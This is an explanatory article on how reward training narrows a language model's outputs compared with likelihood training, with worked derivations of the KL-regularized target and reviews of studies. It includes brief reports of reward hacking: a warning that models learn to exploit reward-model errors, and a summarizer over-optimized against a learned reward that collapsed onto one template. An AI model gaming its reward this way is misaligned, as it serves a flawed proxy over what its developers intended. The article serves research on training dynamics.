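# Mode-seeking reinforcement learning, mode-covering likelihood training, and what the difference implies for agency

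## What do likelihood training and reward training ask a language model to do?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to texts. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written, which gives them a base model. Most then train it further, on selected examples and on rewards for good answers. Training on prediction spreads probability over everything that occurs in the training text, which researchers call mode-covering. A mode is a region of high probability or high reward, such as one type of answer among several. Training on reward concentrates probability on whatever scores well, which is usually called mode-seeking. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) still introduces the two kinds of training with this contrast. Both terms come from statistics and describe the shape of a distribution.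 Much of the interest in the contrast comes from a separate question, whether a model with a concentrated distribution also pursues goals.

### One program, two descriptions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

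q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A language model represents a distribution over whole texts through next-token distributions, because listing a probability for every text would be impractical. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, counts roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000, whereas a hundred next-token distributions need only about five million numbers. At each position, the network computes one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, all above zero. To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Text drawn this way is an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts.

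A language model can also be described in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The network is the same under both descriptions, but the standard of success differs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) write in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a generative model should capture a diverse distribution of samples, while a policy should choose the optimal action.

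### Entropy and the two directions of KL

Two quantities make the contrast exact. The entropy of a distribution p measures how spread out it is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy ln 2, about 0.69, and a coin that always lands heads has entropy 0. An even choice among ten tokens has entropy ln 10, about 2.3.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and its value usually changes if they are swapped. Let p be a fixed target and q the model in training.

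Forward KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) [log p(x) − log q(x)]

Reverse KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) [log q(x) − log p(x)]

Forward KL averages over texts from the target and is large when the model gives little probability to something the target contains. Reverse KL averages over the model's own texts, and it is large when the model produces texts that are unlikely under the target.

*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the gradients of forward and reverse KL with respect to the model's scores. The forward KL gradient is q − p, so a neglected item gets an upward push equal to its full shortfall, p − q, however small its probability under the model has become. The reverse KL gradient has a factor of q, so an item that the model has almost stopped producing gets almost no push in either direction.

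### Likelihood training is forward KL to the data

In pre-training, p is the distribution of the training text. The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log q(x), which in practice is the average of −log q over the texts in the corpus. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of forward KL gives

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log q(x) = cross-entropy(p, q) − H(p)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the data, so any change to the model that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount. Statisticians call minimizing the cross-entropy "maximum likelihood" because it selects the parameters under which the observed corpus is most probable. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the loss splits into one term per token, which is the form developers compute.

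Mode coverage seems to be a side effect of likelihood training rather than the reason for using it. Trainers have samples of human text but no formula for the probability of a given text under p. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) proves that forward KL is the only member of a broad family, the f-divergences, whose gradient trainers can estimate from such samples alone. In reinforcement learning, trainers can score any text but have no collection of ideal texts to sample from, so they sample from the model.

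Forward KL penalizes a model for dropping any behavior found in the data. Each text x contributes p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], where p is the data distribution and q is the model's, and this term grows without limit as q(x) goes to zero while p(x) stays positive. A corpus contains both careful and botched proofs, and both courteous and abusive replies, and the loss is lowest when the model gives each its actual share. But the term grows slowly. If a behavior makes up 1% of the data and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the contribution is 0.01 × ln 10,000, or about 0.09. At one in a trillion it is still only 0.23. A model of limited capacity can therefore handle a rare behavior badly without raising the loss much, but it cannot discard a common one.

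Forward KL also has no term for texts that are absent from the data. Probability assigned to them increases the loss only indirectly, by leaving less for the texts that are present. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one. Deployed systems commonly exclude the least likely tokens when they generate text.

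Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training on chosen demonstrations, uses the same loss with a different p. The demonstrations may come from human writers or from a stronger model. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that, in the second case, minimizing forward KL to the stronger model is ordinary supervised learning on its samples. In both cases, "mode-covering" means that the model covers whatever the demonstrations contain, which may not be varied. If they all have one tone and one format, a model that matches them perfectly will reach the lowest possible loss and still be narrow.

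### The reward objective

Reinforcement learning replaces the corpus with a reward function r, which gives each text a number. The model writes, the reward function scores what it wrote, and training raises the average score:

J(q) = average of r(x) over texts x that the model itself produces

This formula has no term for variety. Korbak and colleagues show that its optimum puts all probability on the single best text or, if several tie for best, only on those. They stress that a bad reward or poor search does not cause this, since any probability on a second-best text would lower J even if r captured human preferences perfectly.

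Trainers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a fixed model that is normally the one from which training started:

J(q) = average of r(x) − β · KL(q ‖ reference)

The regularization strength β sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the reference model. The objective with this penalty has an exact solution, which is the reference model reweighted by reward, and much of the argument about mode-seeking depends on it. Reward training usually includes the penalty, but *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) states the standard objective for automatically checked tasks as expected reward alone, and Jha and colleagues keep the penalty with a coefficient of only 0.01.

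In a single step of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reward training, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If some other type of correct answer did not appear among the eight, it has no advantage, and the update can raise its probability only incidentally. In likelihood training, the corpus would keep supplying examples of that type.

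The reward comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then use its predictions as the reward when training the language model. Such a reward can apply to almost any text, but it is noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. They also warn that a language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model.

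A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", keeps the objective of human-feedback training but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward, usually 1, for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This reward has little noise, but correct answers may be rare, and then the difficulty is finding any. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats verifiable and human-feedback rewards as complementary, since a check works only where one can objectively verify the output, and even there it captures a narrow notion of quality.

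### The textbook picture

The standard illustration uses single numbers instead of language. Half the data come from a bell curve, or Gaussian, centered on −3 and half from one centered on +3, each with standard deviation 1. The model is a single Gaussian with an adjustable mean and standard deviation. No setting makes it match the data, so the two directions of KL can be minimized by different settings.

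Under forward KL, the best-fitting curve has the same mean and variance as the data. The mean is 0. The variance is 10, which is the variance within each curve (1) plus the squared distance of its center from the mean (9), so the standard deviation is about 3.2. The fitted curve covers both peaks and is highest in the gap between them. About a quarter of its samples fall between −1 and +1, where only about 2% of the data lie.

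Under reverse KL, the best fit sits on one peak, with a mean close to +3 or −3 and a standard deviation close to 1. Wherever this model produces samples, its density is about twice that of the data, because the data have only half their mass there. The logarithm of that ratio is about ln 2 at nearly every sample, so the divergence is also about ln 2. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves more generally that if the components of a target do not overlap, a model that matches one of them exactly has a reverse KL of minus the logarithm of that component's weight. The bell curves here overlap slightly, so the divergence is just below ln 2.

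Computing both divergences for both fits shows how lopsided the costs are:

| Fitted curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: mean 0, standard deviation 3.2 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow: mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Dropping a peak carries a very large penalty under forward KL but a small one under reverse KL, and the reverse KL penalty doesn't depend on what the model has dropped. If the left-hand peak were at −300 instead of −3, the reverse KL of the narrow fit would still be ln 2, while its forward KL would be in the tens of thousands. The gradient also doesn't move the model back toward the dropped peak, because a model that sits on the right-hand peak draws practically no samples near the other one.

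The curves in this picture are wide or narrow because the model is too simple to fit its target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a sufficiently flexible model can match a target with many peaks under either direction of KL. Large neural networks are very flexible, so we can't assume that pre-training gives the wide curve and reinforcement learning the narrow one. When reward training does narrow a language model, the narrowing needs a different explanation.

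### From concentration to agency

If reward training does concentrate a model's output, whether that makes the model more of an agent depends on the definition of agency. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses the term broadly, for persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it goes, in an environment that includes people. A narrower definition is more useful here: a system has agency to the extent that it chooses actions for their effect on an outcome, and changes them when circumstances change.

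The definition follows *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which describes an agent, roughly, as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set a different one if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

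Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so a policy trained purely for reward goes right every time and has zero entropy. A model fitted by likelihood to records of mice that went right on 80% of runs would also go right on about 80% of runs.

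If the cheese is now moved so that it is on the left with probability 0.7, and the mouse knows this, a mouse that went right to get cheese will go left and still succeed 70% of the time, while a mouse with a fixed habit of going right will succeed 30% of the time. Before the move, an observer could not have told the two apart, because both put all their probability on going right.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen generally does not count as an agent, because it will not adapt if the effects of its actions change. The training process does count, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Language models are a less clear case. Their parameters are also fixed after training, but a prompt can describe the changed circumstances, and the same parameters may then produce a different action.

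The mouse example shows the difference between two kinds of consistency. Across-sample consistency means giving similar outputs when the same prompt is sampled repeatedly, and low entropy guarantees it. Agency requires across-situation consistency, which means steering toward the same outcome when circumstances change, by acting differently if necessary. Reward training directly changes the probabilities of outputs in the situations that occur during training. It is an open question whether concentrating probability on fewer outputs in those situations also gives a model agency or only makes its output narrower.

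## Is reward maximization really mode-seeking?

Reward training with a KL penalty is mode-seeking in the textbook sense that it minimizes a reverse KL. But a flexible model can match its target under either direction of KL, so whether the result is narrow also depends on the target distribution, which is the distribution that perfectly optimizing the training objective would produce. For pre-training, the target is the distribution of the training text. For reward training, nobody specifies the target in advance, but we can derive it from the objective with a few lines of algebra.

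### Deriving the target

Written out as sums over texts, the penalized objective is

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) [log q(x) − log reference(x)]

Both sums weight each text by q(x), so they merge into one. Taking −β outside gives

J(q) = −β Σ q(x) [log q(x) − log reference(x) − r(x)/β]

The last two terms in the bracket are together minus the logarithm of reference(x) · exp(r(x)/β). This product gives every text a positive weight. The weights do not sum to 1, but dividing each of them by their sum, Z, produces a probability distribution:

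G(x) = reference(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The logarithm of a text's weight is therefore log G(x) + log Z. Substituting this, and using the fact that q sums to 1, we get

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ G)

Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on q, so training cannot change the first term. It can only lower KL(q ‖ G), which reaches zero only when q equals G, so G is the unique optimum. Differentiating removes log Z and leaves

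∇J(q) = −β ∇KL(q ‖ G)

so a step that raises J is also a step that lowers the reverse KL to G. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of the same identity and states its conditions: rewards must have an upper limit, and the reference model must give every text some probability, as softmax models do.

The penalty contains a different divergence, KL(q ‖ reference). Minimizing it alone would return the model to its starting point. Combined with the reward, it becomes a divergence from G.

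One could sample from G without any training by drawing texts from the reference model, keeping each with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest available reward, and discarding the rest. This procedure always keeps texts with the highest reward, and a lower β makes it less likely to keep any others. On a hard problem, it might need millions of draws for each text it keeps. Reward training is meant to make the model sample from G directly, so that one draw is enough.

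### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for G as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior distribution. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood, and G is the posterior. Their derivation assumes that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r(x)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. Rewards with an upper limit can always be made to meet this assumption by subtracting a constant from all of them, which changes Z but not G.

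Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, G is the distribution of texts that the reference model would write, given that they are inoffensive. Halving β squares the likelihood, as if two independent judges had both passed the text, and β = 0.001 corresponds to a thousand such judges. With a low β, the reward therefore counts as very strong evidence. That seems reasonable for an automatic check of a mathematical answer, but it is harder to justify for a reward model fitted to the judgments of annotators who often disagree.

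Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian reading explains why training with a KL penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. They note that reward maximization without the penalty degrades language models, while some methods that fit a model to a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. Their example is generative distributional control, which minimizes the forward KL to its target and gets results comparable to those of reward training with the penalty. They infer that the usual recipe succeeds because it fits a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. They concede that their account offers limited guidance on settings such as β.

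That gap matters because the formula supports their optimism only for some values of β. A posterior resembles its prior when the evidence is weak, but overwhelming evidence can make it as narrow as the optimum of unpenalized reward training.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A is wrong and gets a reward of 0, while B and C are correct and each get a reward of 1.

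At β = 1 the weights are 0.6 for A, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82 for B and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 for C. Dividing by their sum, about 1.69, gives a target of roughly 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. The wrong answer, A, remains common because at this β the extra reward doesn't justify moving further from the reference model. At β = 0.1 each correct answer's weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, instead of e. A's share falls to about 7 in 100,000, and B and C divide the rest three to one, as in the reference model. Lowering β further changes little, since A's share is already negligible and the ratio of B to C doesn't depend on β.

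Now suppose C's reward rises to 1.1, perhaps because C is a slightly more polite version of B or because the reward model made a small error in C's favor.

| β | Equal rewards: A, B, C | C earns 1.1: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356, 0.483, 0.161 | 0.350, 0.475, 0.175 |
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.750, 0.250 | 0.000, 0.525, 0.475 |
| 0.091 | 0.000, 0.750, 0.250 | 0.000, 0.500, 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.000, 0.750, 0.250 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 |

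At β = 1, the extra tenth of a point makes almost no difference. At about 0.091, it exactly offsets the reference model's three-to-one preference for B, so the two correct answers are equally likely. At 0.01, C has nearly all the probability, and B's share is about 1 in 7,000. As β falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the target first becomes more even between the two correct answers and then collapses onto C, so β does not simply trade diversity against reward.

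All the targets in the table come from the same objective, with the same KL direction. Some cover both correct answers well, but one gives almost no probability to an answer that earns 91% of the maximum reward.

### What decides coverage

GX-Chen and colleagues derive these patterns in general by comparing two texts under G. Z cancels in the comparison, leaving

log [G(x₁) / G(x₂)] = log [reference(x₁) / reference(x₂)] + [r(x₁) − r(x₂)] / β

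Coverage therefore depends on the reference model's probabilities and on differences in reward divided by β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

Suppose the two texts are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the target favors the higher-reward text by e¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1, because the odds grow exponentially with the reward gap. Long texts are seldom equally likely, and two answers of several hundred tokens can easily differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ under the reference model. But a mode is a type of answer, and its probability is the sum over all texts of that type. These totals differ far less between two common types. If every answer of one type earns 0.1 more than every answer of another,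 a β of 0.001 effectively removes the second type from the target.

Such a target still gives every text some probability, but a text with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ will almost never be sampled. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats the nonzero probabilities as proof that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, since the optimum cannot be deterministic or confined to a few actions. But coverage requires good answers to have an appreciable probability, not just a nonzero one. GX-Chen and colleagues accordingly define a multimodal target as one in which all high-reward samples are highly probable.

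When two answers earn the same reward, as correct answers usually do under an automatic check, the last term of the formula is zero, so the odds between them are the same in the target as in the reference model at every β. If one method of proof accounts for 1% of the reference model's correct answers, it also accounts for 1% of the target's. Its absolute probability can rise, as C's did from 0.1 to 0.25, but only because wrong answers have lost probability.

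GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a way in which the objective produces collapse, since a rare correct answer stays rare. Dymetman calls the same distribution the "filtered model", meaning the reference model restricted to correct answers, and treats it as ideal because it retains as much of the reference model's structure as perfect accuracy allows. They agree on the mathematics but use different standards of comparison. The filtered model is often narrow compared with an even spread over correct answers, but it keeps all the variety of the reference model's own correct answers. If training makes a model less varied than the filtered model, equal rewards can't be the reason.

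One of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that training does go further. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally if the format was right. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. A lopsided target could account for many of those runs. But the target odds of 1 to 2 were the same in every run, so something in the course of training must also have contributed for some runs to end on 1 and others on 2.

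When two texts differ in both reward and reference probability, they are equally probable in the target at one value of β, which equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One good region had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of about −4.05 under the reference model; another had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of about −5.95. The tie should therefore occur at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy favored the region with higher reference probability at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward region at β = 0.10. They also used the tie condition to design a modified reward, MARA, which makes all sufficiently good answers equally probable in the target.

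### Reversing the penalty

If reverse KL were the cause of narrowing, an obvious remedy would be to turn the penalty around and subtract β · KL(reference ‖ q), a forward KL, in the hope of protecting coverage. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it leads to a different target,

G_fwd(x) = β · reference(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers have equal rewards, their denominators are equal, and the reference model's odds survive just as before.

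With the penalty reversed, equal rewards for B and C, and β = 0.1, the wrong answer A keeps about 5.8% of the probability, compared with less than 0.01% under the usual penalty, and the ratio of B to C is still three to one. With C's reward at 1.1 and β = 0.01, C gets about 96.5% of the probability and B about 3%. Under the reversed penalty, a lower-reward answer's share therefore falls more gently as β decreases, roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. But bad answers keep more probability too, and at low β the target is still concentrated.

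The reversed penalty doesn't turn reward training into forward-KL training either. The gradient of a forward KL to a fixed target h depends on the ratio h(x)/q(x), while the gradient of the reward term depends on r(x) alone, because the reward is averaged over texts the model produces. To make the two match for every q, h(x) would have to contain the product r(x) · q(x), which changes with q. So no fixed target makes the two gradients proportional, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. Minimizing the forward KL to G would mean supervised training on samples from G, which trainers usually can't obtain.

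The two versions of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper differ on how much the type of KL matters. In the October 2025 preprint, coverage depends primarily on regularization strength and on the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, rather than on the type of KL. In the final version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the regularizer has a larger role because it determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. The three-answer example supports the later wording, since B's share at β = 0.01 is about 200 times larger under the reversed penalty. Both versions keep the main result that low β and equal verifiable rewards tend to put the target's mass on a single high-reward region under either penalty.

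An entropy bonus, another common addition to the objective, also changes the target. If training adds η times the model's entropy to J, the target derived in the preprint is proportional to reference(x) raised to the power β/(β + η), times exp(r(x)/(β + η)). With β and η equal, the reference model's three-to-one preference for B becomes about 1.7 to one. With the entropy bonus alone, the reference model no longer affects the target, and equally rewarded answers are equally likely. The balance between B and C changes even though training minimizes a reverse KL in each case. Reward gaps still have an exponential effect, so a weak entropy bonus doesn't prevent collapse onto the highest-reward answer.

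Trainers may not know which KL penalty they are using. A program can't sum over all texts, so it estimates the KL from samples. Code for GRPO, the group-based algorithm introduced earlier, commonly averages log [q/reference] + reference/q − 1. This is a correct estimate of KL(q ‖ reference), but Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating it gives the gradient of KL(reference ‖ q) instead. The calculation leaves out how a parameter change affects which texts the model samples. Without that effect, the gradient of the logarithm averages to zero, leaving only the gradient of the ratio, which was included only to make the estimate less noisy. This result holds for a single draw. For sequences, doing the calculation token by token doesn't give the exact gradient of any divergence between whole-text distributions.

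Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four ways of adding the penalty and found that only subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward gives the intended gradient on average. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, this method gave better results both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. GRPO's version trained stably but optimized a different objective from the one in the formula. Identifying a model's target therefore requires knowing how the code computed the penalty as well as the published value of β.

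This makes one popular explanation of narrowing less convincing. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes GRPO's concentration on the first good solution it finds to the mode-seeking behavior of reverse KL minimization. If the code applies the KL penalty in the other direction, training isn't minimizing a reverse KL to G, and the concentration would have to come from the reward term or from the order in which the model discovers solutions.

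### When the model cannot match the target

The argument so far assumes that the model can represent G. Large networks are flexible, but matching G may demand more than flexibility. To write a text one token at a time in the proportions that G requires, the model would have to choose each token with probability proportional to

reference(next token | text so far) × the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations

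With a verifiable reward and a low β, that average is essentially the chance that the reference model would go on to reach a correct answer. So at every step of an unfinished proof, the model would have to estimate how likely each continuation is to succeed. Dymetman cites results showing that for some models and quite simple checks, no model that writes token by token can match the filtered distribution. Writing out one memorized correct answer is much easier, because the model only has to give high probability to one token at each position.

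When the model can't represent the target distribution, the direction of the KL matters again, as it does when fitting the textbook's single bell curve. Dymetman illustrates this with the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens are the same, which makes nine correct. The model is too simple for the task because its third token depends only on the second. Dymetman ran gradient ascent on the penalized objective at different values of β, computing everything exactly. At β = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0, whereas the trained model's entropy fell to about 0.04 at the lowest β.

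The same simple model resembles the filtered distribution more closely if trainers fit it by forward KL. Its forward KL to that distribution is then about 1.0, against 6.3 after reward training at very low β. But only about 39% of its outputs are correct, hardly more than the 35% it started with. Reward training, which minimizes the reverse KL, made the model more accurate but lost coverage, so neither method gives a trainer both.

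It is hard to judge how closely a large language model resembles this toy example. Dymetman presents the conclusion that a low β drives such models toward collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. Training can also fail to reach a distribution that the model is able to represent. In the same experiment, a model flexible enough to represent the filtered distribution also collapsed at low β when it started from the reference model, because of the path gradient ascent took.

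### Reward with no penalty

Some trainers drop the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. With C's reward at 1.1, the optimal policy then produces only C, so reward maximization is as mode-seeking as it can be.

When rewards are tied, the optimum is no longer unique. If B and C both earn 1, the model scores 1 by always giving B, by always giving C, or by mixing them in any proportion. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy of binary rewards, since infinitely many distributions, from the narrowest to the most varied, earn the same expected reward. Maximizing reward therefore allows the model to collapse onto one answer but doesn't require it.

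A KL penalty with any positive β, however small, removes the ambiguity. Always answering B has a higher KL than dividing answers three to one between B and C, so the mixture scores higher on J by β ln(4/3), or about 0.29β. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the filtered model, which is the correct-answer distribution closest to the reference model. At β = 0, the difference vanishes and J no longer favors the filtered model over other correct-answer distributions. In practice, a very low β comes close to this. At β = 0.001, the mixture leads by about 0.0003 on a score close to 1, and noise in sampled rewards could easily obscure that difference.

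The unpenalized objective doesn't favor any one of several tied optima, so the outcome depends on the starting model, the algorithm and chance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies often collapse onto a narrow subset of equally or nearly equally rewarded behaviors, and its title names expected return as the cause. But when rewards are exactly tied, a varied policy scores as well as a collapsed one, so the optimum alone can't explain the collapse.

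### Direction and target

Pre-training and reward training differ in both the direction of the KL and the target. To separate the two effects, we can swap the directions and keep the targets. Suppose trainers could sample from G at β = 0.01, with C's reward at 1.1, and train on the samples by maximum likelihood. They would be minimizing the forward KL, which is the mode-covering direction, but a flexible model would still give C more than 99.9% of its probability. If they instead minimized the reverse KL to the distribution of human text, a flexible model that reached the minimum would reproduce the full variety of human text. When the model is flexible and reaches the minimum, the target alone determines how narrow or broad the result is.

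Trainers already use something close to the first arrangement. They sample answers from a model, keep those with high rewards and fine-tune the model on them with the same likelihood loss used in pre-training. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret this as minimizing a forward KL to an approximate high-reward target. The loss covers only the answers that were kept.

The direction of the KL still matters in practice, because every real model falls somewhat short of its target. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected the choice of divergence as a remedy for lost diversity, and the formula for G doesn't rule out such a remedy. Changing the divergence can change the target, as the reversed penalty does, and it can change which errors an imperfect model makes. But if a model is flexible enough to come close to its target, the target mostly determines how diverse its outputs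 are. The target is narrow when the reward gap is large relative to β or the reference model was already lopsided.

Researchers often measure coverage by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, an answer sampled from G is at least as likely to be correct on any given problem as one from the reference model, so a model that reached G would have a pass@k at least as high for every k. Yet Dymetman cites several studies in which pass@k at large k fell below that of the base model. Reaching the penalized optimum can't cause such a decline under this reward, so the cause must be a missing penalty, a model that cannot represent G, or training that does not reach G.

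## How much do language models narrow under reinforcement learning, and why?

Reward-trained models do narrow, sometimes further than their training target requires. How far depends on which of four things one measures. Suppose a tenant asks a model for help with a landlord who won't repair the heating. The model's wording has narrowed if it always phrases its reply the same way. Its content has narrowed if it always makes the same points about tenants' rights, even in different words. Its solution strategy has narrowed if it always proposes a formal letter when a call to the housing inspector would also work. The outcome it pursues has narrowed if it steers toward getting the heating fixed however the landlord responds. This last kind of narrowing, or across-situation consistency, can require variety in the other three, since a tenant whose letter fails needs a different plan.

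Researchers have mostly measured narrowing in wording and content, which software can compare easily. Studies of mathematics and programming measure strategy indirectly, through the range of problems a model can solve. None of the measurements below tests whether a model keeps steering toward one outcome when circumstances change, though an informal experiment from 2022 came closest.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

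*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher writing as janus, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", davinci gave many different answers. text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that the question had no single answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%.

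The difference was starker for random numbers. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. In text-davinci-002, a single number, usually 97, 33 or 42, took between about 10% and 70% of the probability, depending on the prompt. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 gave the highest number the most probability. But when janus made the prompt look like a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution than davinci did. So the model could still produce a nearly uniform distribution, though it did not by default.

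The further training changed the model's next-token distribution in a way that no single change in temperature could undo. Temperature is a sampling setting that sharpens this distribution when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1. If the training had only lowered the model's temperature, raising it again should have restored the variety. But raising it to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text degenerated into nonsense before it became more varied.

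janus also edited the model's answers partway through and let it continue. It usually accommodated the edit and then returned to almost the same closing sentence, which left the reality of bugs for each individual to decide. Only after several edits did it reach a different conclusion. janus called these endings "attractors" and thought that the behavior resembled a goal-directed agent more than it resembled a base model's simulation of many possible texts. The edits never blocked the usual ending, though, and a sentence that is likely after almost any answer would return just as reliably. To find a goal, one would have to close off the usual route to the ending and see whether the model found another.

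The post's original title attributed text-davinci-002's behavior to reinforcement learning from human feedback. janus later added a correction saying that several credible sources had reported that OpenAI did not train the model that way. OpenAI had said only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. janus had by then discussed the model's behavior with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had contradicted the assumption. The observations about wording and content still stand, but they are not evidence about reinforcement learning. The post's one example that does provide such evidence is a summarizing model that OpenAI researchers had optimized too hard against a learned reward. The model ended up using one template for nearly every post it summarized, including misspellings such as "postponees".

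### A controlled comparison of wording and content

Attributing narrowing to reward training requires comparing models that differ only in that step. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using LLaMA 7B, an open base model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then trained the fine-tuned model against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. As a third condition, they sampled 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This procedure, called best-of-N sampling, applies the same reward without changing the model's parameters.

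They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries varied. The first measure counts distinct word sequences, to capture wording. The second uses the distance between numerical representations of the summaries' meaning, to capture content. The third counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, which is closer to logical content. The reward-trained model's summaries were much less varied in wording and general meaning than the fine-tuned model's, but there was no meaningful difference in how varied their claims were.

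Kirk and colleagues also found that the reward-trained model's summaries of different posts resembled one another slightly more than the fine-tuned model's did, which suggests that a common style had spread across inputs. Best-of-N sampling showed no such loss of diversity on the first two measures, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain the loss, and training the model on those preferences must have added to it.

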